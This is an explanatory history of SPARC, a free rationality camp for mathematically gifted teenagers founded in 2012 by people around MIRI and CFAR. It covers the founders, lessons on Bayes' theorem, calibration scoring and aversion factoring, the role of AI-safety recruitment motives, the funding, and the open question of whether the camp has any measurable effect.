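# SPARC: the founding of a rationality camp for young mathematicians in 2012 and what it taught

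## How the camp was founded in 2012, and by whom

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a free summer camp in California for high school students who are exceptionally able in mathematics and science. It mainly teaches applied rationality, the use of probability, decision theory and research on cognitive bias to form beliefs and make everyday choices. The camp has run every year since August 2012, when it lasted a week at UC Berkeley. Later camps have been longer, and EA Forum's *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition* lists California State University, East Bay as their usual location. In a 2026 funding request on Manifund, a website where donors back projects, the organisers described a ten-day program for roughly 30 students, directed by Yan Zhang, a mathematics professor at San Jose State University.

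Two linked organisations sponsored the first camp: the Singularity Institute, which worked on risks from advanced AI, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning and decision-making. Several of the camp's founders later worked in AI safety, the research and policy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Accounts differ on how much AI had to do with the founding.

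### The Singularity Institute and its workshops

The Singularity Institute was a nonprofit based in Berkeley. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and its notices from 2012 now appear online under that name. Its researchers worked on what they called Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose goals would keep it safe for humanity. They considered advanced AI an existential risk, meaning one that could lead to human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Many of the institute's supporters met on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning that grew up around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's researchers.

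The institute's interest in teaching rationality came partly from its work on AI. Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, volunteered to look for a remedy, according to a 2016 article in *The New York Times* quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. That summer the institute ran an eight-day "minicamp" and then a ten-week program. *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011) describes the plans for the longer program, which included six days a week of lectures, exercises and meditation, drawing lessons to train attention to detail, and practice at making requests that other people were sure to refuse. Several readers objected that ten weeks was too long for an untried curriculum, and one advised starting with a single week.

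The 2012 programs were much shorter. Salamon's *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012) advertised two three-day camps, in May and June, and an eight-day camp from 21 to 28 July. Participants paid $650 or $1,500. Each day was to have five hours of core sessions, mostly exercises, on subjects such as rough numerical estimation, everyday uses of Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence) and social skills. The instructors were Yudkowsky, Salamon, Julia Galef, Andrew Critch, Michael Smith and the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser. Salamon also published results from an anonymous exit survey of the 2011 minicamp. On a scale of zero to ten, participants gave a mean answer of 9.3 when asked whether they were glad they had come, and 6.9 when asked whether their lives would go significantly differently as a result. They answered just after an intense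 week together, but the results help to explain why the staff went on to build an organisation around the workshops.

That organisation was CFAR. According to Timelines Wiki, it was incorporated in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation and became the Center for Applied Rationality on 10 July 2012. In between, the staff used the working name "Rationality Group". Critch, in *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, lists himself, Salamon, Galef and Smith as the four co-founders. CFAR's mission page, which Leo and Pablo (2020) quote in the EA Forum's wiki, lists the same four.

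Muehlhauser explained the split to donors in July 2012, in his post *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012). A separate CFAR would take over the rationality training, leaving the institute free to concentrate on research, as its supporters wanted. He hoped to finish the launch before January 2013. The first SPARC therefore took place while the two organisations were still separating, which is one reason it is hard to say whose camp it was.

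### From the first notices to the August camp

On 20 April 2012, Art of Problem Solving, a company that trains students for mathematics competitions, published a blog post about the camp titled "New Free Summer Camp On Math and Rationality". According to Timelines Wiki, the post said the camp would run at UC Berkeley from 6 to 13 August and would be open to high school students, from rising freshmen to graduating seniors.

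The institute published its own first account on 8 May, in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012). It told supporters that several of its staff were developing a rationality camp for high school students of exceptional mathematical ability, in collaboration with Paul Christiano "and a few others". Christiano was a research associate at the institute. He had represented the United States at the 2008 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), had a mathematics degree from MIT, and became a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley. According to Ford (2014), in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, he became interested in rationality as an undergraduate, when he was trying to choose a career and thinking about its effect on the world. The same progress report introduced CFAR under its final name.

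On 2 June Muehlhauser included SPARC in a series of LessWrong posts on ways to "purchase" a reduction in AI risk. *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (Muehlhauser, 2012) put the camp's cost at roughly $30,000 and listed it beside two other projects. One was to print the opening chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan novel, for leading mathematics and computer science departments. The other was to send bright students copies of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of scholarly essays.

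The discussion under the post shows that the organisers put the camp together quickly. They set up its website in a hurry and filled the places partly by mailing invitations to students they wanted. One reader compared the dates with those of seven established summer programs and found that SPARC would begin before three of them had ended, but it was too late to change the dates that year. A reader of the July fundraising post pointed out that a coalition of academic libraries already used the acronym, and was told that the name might change after the first camp.

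SPARC opened on 6 August, nine days after the last minicamp closed, and Critch taught at both. He wrote in his post *Rationality as a social movement* that CFAR ran four workshops in 2012, three for adults and one for high school students, and that he helped teach all of them. So SPARC drew on lessons CFAR had been trying out on adults since May.

MIRI named itself and CFAR as the camp's sponsors, and Christiano as "a primary organizer", in its *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Christiano wrote in the newsletter's summary that the camp had attracted many of the best high school mathematicians and given them "a roughly even mix of LessWrong-style rationality and technical foundations for probabilistic reasoning". In July MIRI (2012) had advertised "a camp on the advanced math of rationality" in its appeal for donations, but by Christiano's account only about half of the teaching was technical.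 He added that the students were enthusiastic and that the reception matched that of CFAR's other programs. He gave no survey figures and was writing for MIRI's supporters, so his summary is better evidence of what the organisers taught than of how well it worked.

### What the camp was for

The institute was open about its own interest. In the April progress report, the staff called SPARC "a major step forward in our efforts to locate elite young math talent" who might be useful in their research. Muehlhauser wrote in a June post that work on Friendly AI would require new mathematics, so the institute wanted mathematicians. It wanted young ones because he believed they were more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, less entrenched in careers and better at inventing new mathematics. Commenters disputed the last point. One cited research in which mathematicians' output peaks around age 30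 while the average quality of their work holds steady, then recalled other studies in which middle-aged scientists were the most productive.

Yet in the same post Muehlhauser wrote that SPARC would have no classes on existential risk. He expected the camp to draw talented students towards "efficient altruism in general". A similar name, effective altruism, became the standard one for the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. In July he repeated that there would be no such classes, but added that some students might become interested in Friendly AI "by osmosis". That year's minicamps for adults included a class or two on AI safety, so leaving the subject out of SPARC was a choice about this audience.

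The two statements are compatible, because an organisation can hope to recruit from a camp without teaching its cause there, so long as the students meet its people. An exchange under the June post supports this. A reader asked why SPARC should be more effective than Ross and PROMYS, two long-running mathematics programs, and someone on the organisers' side answered that those programs did not teach the same material "and they don't put these young students into contact with us". A donor who gave CFAR $6,000 in July likewise expected the money to return to the institute "in the form of recruiting top talent". The donor was thinking of CFAR as a whole, but SPARC was one of the projects the appeal had put forward.

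It is less certain how far the teachers shared the institute's purpose. Christiano belonged to both groups, and in his September summary he wrote only of benefits to CFAR, which would learn how to reach a wider audience and gain a good reputation. Ford, introducing him in February 2014 as CFAR's program manager for SPARC, described a hope that students would reflect on their own effect on the world, a broad aim that is not specific to AI. Motives inside CFAR also varied. Years later, one of its leaders recalled that AI risk had remained a substantial personal motive after CFAR dropped the subject from its official classes, but thought that Galef and some others did not share that motive.

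Critch gave another reason for the camp. He argued that mathematically gifted young people often compartmentalize their analytical skills and never gain the confidence to apply them to their own lives or to the world at large. He thought this mattered beyond the students because people misjudge large-scale problems unless they make an effort to reason about them, so society needs its best analytical minds to care about such problems. He made this argument in *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising*, an appeal from about 2015. The date is inferred from his mention of a recent open letter on AI safety, signed by Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis, which appeared in January of that year. He was writing in retrospect and to raise money, but he said that this had been the aim in 2012.

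Some evidence from the time supports him. In spring 2012 Critch and Nisan Stiennon, a mathematician at Stanford, ran a weekly seminar in Berkeley's mathematics department on "Math, Productivity, Happiness & Decision-making". Critch's summary, later reprinted in *Rationality as a social movement*, invited mathematicians to apply their analytical strengths to goals such as being happier, getting things done and helping other people. So the idea behind the later fundraising appeal was already in use at Berkeley a few months before the camp.

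AI features more prominently in accounts from the second half of the decade. Kumar (2016) published a grant summary, *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt*, for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. It describes a proposal for a camp that would emphasize AI and choosing a high-impact career, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration". Slides by Christiano (2017), *SPARC*, include the line "This year, added explicit discussion" of AI's impacts and ethics. This implies that earlier camps had no such sessions, which is consistent with what Muehlhauser promised in 2012.

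A student at one of the later camps made the most explicit claim about SPARC's original purpose, writing on LessWrong that people around CFAR had started it to interest mathematics students in effective altruism and in AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. The student added that the camp's focus had since broadened. This account roughly matches the Singularity Institute's hopes, but the student was writing in hindsight and was not there at the founding. The records from 2012 do not show that all of the organisers had that purpose, and they show that the first camp's classes did not cover existential risk.

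### Who the founders were

In its 2012 notices the institute named one organiser, Christiano. The fullest list of founders comes from Davey (2018), *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders*, an interview with Zhang for the Future of Life Institute. Davey credits five people with creating SPARC: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Critch, Salamon and Zhang. He calls them "AI researchers and safety advocates" and says the problems they set out to address included gaps in students' education about AI. The interview belonged to a series on AI safety grants, which may partly explain the emphasis on AI. In 2012 several of the five were still students or recent graduates.

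An older list divides the work differently. Critch wrote it in the months before the second camp in August 2013, when he was looking for people to help develop the curriculum. He named Christiano and Steinhardt, together with CFAR, as the organisers, and himself, Stiennon and Zhang as other instructors. Critch was describing who would do what at the coming camp, while Davey was describing who had begun it.

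The evidence that Christiano was a founder is the strongest, because the institute identified him as an organiser both before and just after the first camp. Steinhardt, a doctoral student in AI at Stanford, appears on both later lists and has publicly introduced himself as the camp's co-creator. Critch taught at the first camp, wrote of its beginnings as something "we" did, and in 2013 asked anyone with funding ideas to write to Christiano, Steinhardt or himself. The evidence for Salamon is Davey's list, which is consistent with her position as a co-founder of CFAR and a member of the institute's staff, several of whom worked on the plans. That list is also the evidence for Zhang, and it may well have come from him, since he was the person Davey interviewed. Stiennon was an early instructor, but he is not named as a founder on either list.

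Qiaochu Yuan, a mathematician in Berkeley, also taught at SPARC in its early years, but he arrived after the founding. Salamon invited him to a CFAR workshop in January 2013, which he described soon afterwards in Yuan (2013), *Thoughts on the January CFAR workshop*. In a retrospective published on 18 February 2014, Yuan (2014), *The January 2013 CFAR workshop*, he wrote that it was his first CFAR workshop and that he had also visited the March workshop, taught at the July one and "taught at SPARC". The only SPARC between those two dates was the camp of 5 to 17 August 2013, so Yuan was an instructor at the second camp, and he did not describe himself as a founder.

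## What the founders taught, and how it changed

No timetable or class list from the first SPARC appears to survive in public. The best evidence of what the organisers taught in August 2012 is what they wrote about it afterwards. The earliest detailed description is in Critch's call for help with the 2013 camp. Critch expected to change the curriculum a good deal, but he planned to keep three teaching objectives from 2012 because the students had seemed to like them:

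- Mathematical tools for thinking about large-scale decisions. His examples included basic machine learning methods and ways to judge how well a public policy or a charity works.
- The skill of noticing common cognitive biases, in oneself and in others, when choosing a career or a project.
- Practice in productivity and people skills, such as talking comfortably to strangers and managing one's habits, so that students could join teams working on important problems.

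Steinhardt recalled a less orderly beginning, in which the organisers listed things they wished they had known in high school, turned them into courses and borrowed other courses from CFAR's workshops. He said they did not really know what they were doing and mainly wanted to get the camp started. They asked only later what the courses had in common. He then named statistics, programming and life skills as the main themes, because very able quantitative students need all three to apply their ability in a mostly non-quantitative world.

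The two accounts are compatible if Critch was describing a pattern he noticed afterwards in the 2012 classes, rather than the organisers' original plan. His 2013 objectives don't include programming, but his appeal from about 2015, *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising*, lists it with mathematics, cognitive science and economics. By then the instructors were also preparing more carefully, testing most of their lectures on volunteers and teaching the best ones at the camp.

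The closest thing to a timetable from 2012 is the week-by-week schedule that Critch published in *MPHD at Berkeley* for the Berkeley seminar he and Stiennon ran that spring. Critch spoke on causal diagrams for personal decisions and on how to revise beliefs, and Stiennon spoke on calibration. Salamon led one session on the feeling of fooling oneself and another on Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built from a few plausible guesses. Other speakers covered to-do lists, memorising with flashcard software, and overcoming shyness by making requests that people will probably turn down. Speakers had 10 to 15 minutes before the audience broke into small groups. The seminar ended in late April, so Critch had this material ready when he taught at SPARC in August, though he may not have used all of it.

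### Bayes' theorem

In *Things SPARC*, Chen recalled technical classes on Bayes' theorem from his time at the camp, where he was a student in 2013 and 2014 and a counselor in 2015.

The theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of seeing it whether or not the hypothesis is true.

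Suppose a student writes to a friend, hears nothing for a day and wonders whether the friend is annoyed. Before writing, the student would have put the chance of that at 10%. An annoyed friend would stay silent for a day 80% of the time, and a friend who was not annoyed, 30% of the time. Out of 100 such friends, 10 are annoyed, and 8 of those stay silent. Of the other 90, 27 stay silent. So 8 of the 35 silent friends, or about 23%, are annoyed. The silence has more than doubled the probability, but the friend is probably just busy. A common mistake is to jump to the 80% and forget how unlikely annoyance was to begin with.

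Critch's seminar session on the theorem was about making this kind of revision a habit. Its title included the phrase "Internalizing Bayesian updating", and the session came with a worksheet for a game called "Really Getting Bayes".

At least one of CFAR's leaders also had AI in mind, and later recalled wanting Bayes' theorem in CFAR's curriculum because people needed it, or would find it helpful, to follow the argument about AI risk. The remark was about CFAR's own workshops, but SPARC borrowed from those, so someone who helped shape the material could have seen even a class with no AI in it as serving that purpose.

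### Calibration

People are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 70% of the claims they hold with 70% confidence should turn out to be true. In spring 2012, Critch, Alexei Andreev and Zachary Alethia made a computer game for CFAR that trains this skill. CFAR used it in its workshops, and three professors used it in a course on scientific reasoning. There is no record of the game being used in a SPARC class, but it shows how the camp's teachers thought about calibration.

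Critch, in *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*, explained the rules. The player answers a question with two possible answers, such as which of two very rich people is richer, and states a confidence between 50% and 99%. The score is

log2(p / 0.5)

where p is the probability that the player gave to the true answer. A player who says 70% and is right has p = 0.7. A player who says 70% and is wrong gave the true answer only 30%, so p = 0.3.

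The score is measured in bits. Critch introduced the bit in *Information scoring* with the example of a party where the host draws one of 12 names from a hat. Three of the names belong to Canadian men, so a guest gives a 25% chance that the winner is one of them. The host then whispers that the winner is a man, which leaves six names and raises the guest's probability to 50%. If the winner is a Canadian man, the guest has doubled the probability they gave to the truth, and each doubling is one bit of information. In the game, players are always compared with someone who has no idea and gives each answer 50%.

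The table shows the score for each level of confidence and the average for a player who is right 70% of the time. The game multiplies these figures by 100.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average for someone right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.26 | −0.32 | +0.09 |
| 70% | +0.49 | −0.74 | +0.12 |
| 80% | +0.68 | −1.32 | +0.08 |
| 90% | +0.85 | −2.32 | −0.10 |
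| 99% | +0.99 | −5.64 | −1.00 |

At 70%, the average is 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.3 × 0.74, or about +0.12. At 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 2.32, or about −0.10. So the overconfident player does worse than someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time.

Players score highest on average when they honestly state their probability of being right, however much they know. If a player is right with probability q and states p, the average score is q log2(p / 0.5) + (1 − q) log2((1 − p) / 0.5). Its slope with respect to p is proportional to q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q, where the average is highest.

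Simpler rules can fail this test. Critch considered one in which a correct answer gains, and a wrong answer loses, 20 points at 70% confidence, 40 at 90% and 49 at 99%. Someone who is right 70% of the time would average 8 points by saying 70% and almost 20 by saying 99%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Rewarding calibration alone would not work either, because a player could toss a coin for every answer, say 50% each time and be perfectly calibrated without providing any information.

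It is less clear whether practice with trivia improves judgement elsewhere. Critch hoped it would, because people rely on the same feeling of confidence whatever the subject, and he invited social scientists to test the idea.

There is good evidence that SPARC taught calibration in some form. Chen credited the camp with teaching him to tell 90% confidence from 70%. SPARC's undated *Student life* page mentions a class called "Superforecasting" that combines Bayes' rule with calibration. In its 2026 funding request, SPARC also mentions a "Fermithon", an estimation contest, as a way to improve students' calibration.

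### Aversion factoring

Chen also remembered a class on aversion factoring, a technique for splitting a reluctance to do something into its separate causes and dealing with each. The premise is that no activity is unpleasant as a whole. Someone who hates running may actually dislike sore shins, being watched and the street where they run, and each has its own remedy. Critch developed the technique for his own use, later refined it with others at CFAR, and also gave a TEDx talk about it.

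CFAR taught the technique in five steps:

1. Choose an activity that seems worth doing but that you avoid or do not enjoy.
2. Check that you have a good reason to do it.
3. List the separate things that put you off.
4. Draw a diagram of what causes what.
5. Try solutions to the separate problems.

Critch's own example was climbing trees. He wanted more exercise, and ten minutes a day on his walk to work would add up to about five hours a month with no gym fees. When he asked himself why he kept not doing it, he found that he was afraid of falling and disliked meeting people afterwards in dirty clothes. According to a reader's summary, *Aversion Factoring*, he practised falling, chose climbs that were hard but not high, and bought dark jeans.

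He still climbed less than he had expected, so he paid closer attention during a session and noticed that he hated having sap on his hands. This time he decided the problem was his reaction, since he would soon wash his hands anyway. He held them in mud for ten minutes until the feeling weakened, thought about how little it mattered to his larger goals, and did the same with sap the next day.

The story shows the main choice in the technique, which is whether to change the activity or the feeling. People change the activity if their reluctance points to a real problem, such as the risk of a fall, and otherwise change the feeling, usually by gradual exposure. CFAR warned against trying to remove every aversion, because some protect people from real harm.

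CFAR called the evidence for aversion factoring anecdotal and said the technique did not come from any particular body of psychological research. There is good evidence that exposure therapy and cognitive therapy, given by trained therapists, help people with anxiety disorders, but that does not establish that an exercise built partly on similar ideas works. A writer who later taught aversion factoring on LessWrong doubted that it helped much with large aversions that involve anxiety and recommended it mainly for small inconveniences.

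Students at SPARC seem to have practised some of this. Chen described a class on expanding one's comfort zone in which he learned to climb trees.

### Class time and conversation

In his slides, Christiano described a 12-day camp for 30 students, with 30 hours of class plus labs, other activities and "lots of discussion". He divided the subjects into mathematics and computer science, "decision-making and being a human", and the world outside. Because the students were already very good at quantitative problems, he thought the camp could add most by encouraging them to think as rigorously about everything else, possibly several years earlier than they otherwise would.

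When Christiano wrote "this year" in his slides, he most likely meant the camp of summer 2016, which matters for the history of the AI classes. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the program of a Future of Life Institute conference and the workshop for its grant recipients held just before, lists his talk on education, with the slides attached, on 5 January 2017. He may have prepared the slides for an earlier occasion, however, because his title slide gives his affiliation as UC Berkeley while the program gives it as OpenAI.

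Steinhardt thought that most of SPARC's value came from informal discussion, and considered the amount of time without teaching one of the best things about the camp. According to Davey, the organisers later set aside time for one-on-one conversations and group discussions, and in 2017 they made half of the classes optional at the suggestion of Ofer Grossman, a former student who had joined the staff. The optional classes were still full, which suggests that the students enjoyed them but is weak evidence of how much they learned.

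Zhang, the camp's director, told Davey that students who had won olympiads usually had more to gain from other subjects than from more mathematics. He taught classes on social skills and on signaling, the study of what people's choices communicate to others, and he sometimes led improvisation games. He and his colleagues also tried inviting students who were excellent writers or original thinkers. The camp had classes on cognitive biases, but Zhang thought it more important for staff and students to correct each other's biases openly in everyday conversation.

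The recent format is similar. According to the camp's page for students, they meet in groups of six to eight, mostly for discussion, with three seminars in the morning, electives and activities in the afternoon, and a speaker after dinner. Two days have no classes. Sample classes include "Noticing", a mindfulness practice, and "Statistical street fighting", which uses basic arithmetic to catch dubious claims. Borderless' *SPARC Summer Program*, a listing for the 2026 camp, gives the same examples, so the camp's page probably describes recent years.

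SPARC has also added an emphasis on "agency", by which the organisers mean students' confidence that they can take on projects beyond their schoolwork. According to the 2026 funding request, students at earlier camps built a zip line to carry food between two buildings and wrote software for a real-life version of a Minecraft game.

### Teaching about AI

MIRI hoped in 2012 that the camp would help it find future researchers, but Muehlhauser had said there would be no classes on existential risk. The early curriculum still included some AI. Critch's objectives covered basic machine learning (methods by which computers learn from data), which he grouped with tools for evaluating policies and charities.

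The explicit discussion of AI that Christiano mentioned in his slides probably began in 2016. He linked SPARC to AI indirectly, arguing that the camp could identify teenagers with a significant chance of becoming top researchers, and that more thoughtful researchers would make technology more beneficial. This argument depends on some students going on to do important research, whether or not it is on AI safety.

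Davey reported more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk across the 2016 and 2017 camps. Steinhardt taught "Machine Learning" and "Tensorflow", named after Google's software for building machine learning models. Christiano taught "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, taught "Optimization", and Michael Webb taught "Long-Term Thinking on AI and Automization". Judging by their titles, several of these classes were technical or about doing good in general, so probably well under ten were about AI safety itself.

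Instructors also taught the main ideas of effective altruism. Zhang said they did not push students towards the movement, and Davey said they did not push them towards AI either. The official aim, in Zhang's words, was to produce "future leaders in their communities", whether in AI, academia, medicine or law. Davey contrasted SPARC with ESPR, a similar European program it had inspired, which he described as explicitly focused on AI risk.

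In March 2018 Chen added a note to his recollections that SPARC had changed direction substantially since 2015, but he did not say how. CFAR was changing too. One of its leaders recalled that it began running specialised AI safety programs in about 2015 and made AI risk part of its public mission again around 2016.

It is harder to tell how much of the camp is about AI today. SPARC advertised subjects "from causal modeling to cognitive science" on its page for the 2024 camp and did not mention AI. In the 2026 funding request, the organisers listed AI literacy, "more safety oriented", as one of four main topics, along with estimation, causal inference and agency. The difference may partly reflect what each audience wanted to hear, since the page was for applicants and the request was for donors.

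The request does show that AI safety had become a regular subject, taught by staff who had worked at MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, and at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. A former trader taught a class on markets, and other classes covered topology, statistics and type theory, a branch of logic used in programming languages. Guest speakers came from the AI company Anthropic, the payments company Stripe and the investment firm Citadel.

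## Who attended, and what students, funders and critics reported

### How the organisers chose students

From the start, SPARC's organisers looked for students among the best in the country at competition mathematics. Muehlhauser told donors in *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* that most of the students admitted to the first camp had placed in the top 50 of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) or done as well in a similar contest. The USAMO is open only to the few hundred students who do best in earlier rounds. According to an organiser's comment under *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, mailed invitations brought in as many top students as the camp could take.

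In *SPARC 2013 Curriculum Development Workshop*, Critch again described the second camp's students as having top national rankings. He noted that Christiano, Steinhardt and Zhang had all competed at the IMO, so they were recruiting from a competition circuit they knew well. By 2016 the camp had an open application that required no recommendation letters. Davey reported in 2018 that the camp invited 30 to 35 students a year and that most had won olympiads in mathematics or computing. College freshmen could attend by 2019.

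In its 2026 funding request, SPARC said that three of that year's roughly 30 students had competed at the IMO. The United States sends only six students a year to the IMO, a much narrower group than the top 50 of the USAMO, so this figure does not show that standards had fallen since 2012. The organisers said the new students' interests included policy, consciousness and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally).

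This selection makes later reports about the camp harder to interpret. Teenagers who place in the top 50 of a national olympiad often go on to leading universities, research posts and successful companies without attending SPARC. If a student arrives with an interest in how AI models work and later takes a job in AI safety, the camp may have had little to do with it.

### What students said

The most detailed account by a former student is still the one Chen wrote in early 2016, when he was encouraging high school students to apply. He estimated that about a quarter of the life skills he regularly used came from SPARC, and the rest from mathematics contests and living in college dorms.

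Many of his examples were about time. He had learned to drop classes and activities that added little to his life, and he had become more willing to spend money to save time. He organised his thoughts in Workflowy, an outlining program, and credited it with much of his ability to think clearly. He also used expected value, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, to decide whether to try new things. Trying something usually has a small, fixed downside and sometimes a very large benefit, so he concluded that it was often worthwhile. The camp also made him more willing to take unusual paths, such as "essentially dropping out of high school" to train for the IMO. But much of the teaching on social skills had no lasting effect on him.

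Chen thought people underestimated the value of the other students. Mathematics contests create a group where it is cool to think about hard problems, and he believed SPARC did the same for thinking about how to live. If he was right, part of the benefit came from bringing these particular teenagers together, and the same classes might do less for a different group.

He is not a typical witness, since he went back for a second summer and then a third as a counselor. He admitted that it was hard to identify everything he had learned because he could barely remember life before the camp. In his 2018 note about the camp's change of direction, he warned that his account now seemed "significantly less accurate", partly because his views and values had changed, but he did not give a new estimate to replace the quarter.

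No account by a student who attended the 2012 camp appears to be public. The closest evidence is the organisers' impression that the students enjoyed it.

Critical accounts by students are also hard to find, perhaps because people disappointed by a free camp have little reason to write about it years later. One former student of ESPR, the European Summer Program on Rationality, described an "incredibly positive" experience on the EA Forum, but knew others who had quite negative experiences, mostly with the rationality side of the program.

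### What the organisers said about alumni

In his appeal of about 2015, *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising*, Critch wrote that SPARC was "actually working". As evidence, he said that alumni had helped to form, and taken part in, student groups at Harvard and MIT concerned with effective altruism and the future of humanity. He did not say how many alumni were involved or whether they had these interests before the camp.

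Zhang was more cautious when Davey interviewed him in 2018. A few alumni interested in AI had founded AlphaSheets, which made a programmable spreadsheet for finance, and others were running a "hacker house" with people in Silicon Valley. He compared the groups forming among alumni to "a bunch of little sparks" and said he did not know what they would become. In 2026 the organisers wrote that alumni had founded highly valued companies and published notable research, but did not name any. They also listed projects the camp had supported, including college mathematics competitions, retreats for programmers and writers, and help for international and lower-income alumni applying to American colleges.

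There is firmer evidence that some students valued the camp enough to return and work for it. According to CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019), two of that summer's instructors had come as students and then worked as junior counselors, and several other counselors helped to run SPARC throughout the year. Their return doesn't show that the camp made them more capable.

### Why the camp's effect is unknown

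Measuring what SPARC adds would require comparing its students with equally able students who did not attend, and no such comparison appears to have been published. In July 2012 Muehlhauser reported that CFAR had begun a one-year randomized study of reasoning ability and success in life, but the participants came from the June minicamp for adults, not from SPARC.

ESPR has the same problem. Sempere, in *On an RCT for ESPR*, argued that profiles of impressive alumni could not test any claim about the camp, because the students came from a pool of "incredibly bright applicants". He suggested randomly assigning suitable applicants to attend either this year or next, with those who waited as the comparison group. He also wanted to send recorded classes to another group, to see whether a much cheaper program would work as well.

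Sempere had worked on ESPR and thought its reasoning was sound, but he worried about the usual shortcuts for estimating a program's effect. He cited teaching material from MIT's poverty research lab in which weaker methods could produce an estimate four or five times as large as a randomized trial's, or even an effect in the opposite direction. He warned that if funders accepted weak evidence now, camps would have less reason to collect strong evidence, which might take several years.

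A simple calculation shows why it would take so long. Suppose that 10% of suitable applicants would go into AI safety without the camp, and that attending raises this to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196 students

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two thresholds. With 30 students a year, that means about seven camps, followed by a wait for the last students to begin their careers. These percentages are invented, and a smaller effect would take longer still to detect. Even so, SPARC has run every year since 2012, which would have been long enough for a study of this size.

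### Costs and grants

The camp's largest known funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. It explained its first grant in *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016). Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a third in *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* (2022). All three grants went to CFAR, which legally received the camp's money as its fiscal sponsor.

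| Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About $30,000 | Muehlhauser's estimate of the cost of the first camp |
| 2015 | About $90,000 | SPARC's total budget |
| 2016 | $304,000 over two years | Open Philanthropy grant |
| 2018 | $560,000 over two years | Open Philanthropy grant |
| 2022 | $700,000 over two years | Open Philanthropy grant |
| 2026 | $100,000 to $150,000 a year | The organisers' figure for the cost of running the camp |

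The 2026 cost works out at roughly $3,300 to $5,000 per student. The 2022 grant was worth $350,000 a year, more than twice the highest total cost given for 2026, but the two figures may not cover the same things, since the grant also paid for work outside the camp.

Before that first grant, SPARC ran largely on volunteers. It had no full-time staff or financial reserve, and of the five people Open Philanthropy listed as running it, only Salamon was paid for that work. Steinhardt raised money from companies, and the Future of Life Institute was giving about $30,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's grant was meant to pay half the salary of a full-time logistics manager and to fund alumni events, students' travel and unexpected costs. One aim was to give Christiano, Steinhardt and the others more time for their other work, some of which Open Philanthropy also considered important.

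Open Philanthropy wrote that the camp's impact was "difficult for us to assess" because the camp was young and its students were still in high school. It based its decision largely on a high opinion of several instructors and a good impression of the program, formed partly through conversations with people who knew it. Open Philanthropy could see from the students' backgrounds that they were unusually talented, and it hoped some would become interested in effective altruism and in risks from advanced AI. Its main reservation was about CFAR's ability to manage the new employee.

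It also published five questions to ask after making the grant, about who had been hired, how well that person was managed, what the camp could now accomplish, how much time the organisers had saved and how much companies had given. None was about what the students went on to do. When Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2018, it published no results from the first two years and referred readers to the 2016 page for its reasons. The entry for the 2022 grant is just as brief. In it, Good Ventures says that SPARC could encourage students to work on ideas related to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority. The grants therefore show that a well-informed funder remained confident in the camp for at least six years, but they add little independent evidence that the camp worked.

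By 2026 SPARC had $120,000 from quantitative trading firms, and its organisers were looking for other donors because they did not want those firms to be the only sponsors. They planned to spend any new money on students' own projects during and after the camp.

### Comparison with mathematics camps

The organisers' answer did not persuade the reader who had asked in June 2012 why SPARC should be more effective than Ross and PROMYS. The reader had no measure of effectiveness to propose, but suggested that the institute could leave systematic teaching to the established camps and approach some of their students when they were older. Those camps had excellent teachers, long experience and much more money, and the reader thought SPARC would need far more funding to attract the best students. Another reader worried about competing with the camps for the same few people, but thought the camps would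 gladly advertise a free program if the dates did not clash.

In its first year, the camp filled its places with top competitors on a small budget, so the concern about attracting students proved mistaken, at least that year. The question about effectiveness is still open. Chen believed that many students who attended both SPARC and MOP, the training camp for leading American olympiad contestants, would agree that they learned more at SPARC. But Chen liked the camp, and this impression was about how much students learned in general, so a student who wanted to learn number theory might still be better off at Ross.

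### Steering teenagers towards a cause

A more serious objection is that adults with strong views about the future of AI should not use a summer camp to recruit teenagers. Zhang denied that the instructors pushed students towards effective altruism and defended their approach as a healthier form of mentorship. "We expose them to good ideas," he told Davey.

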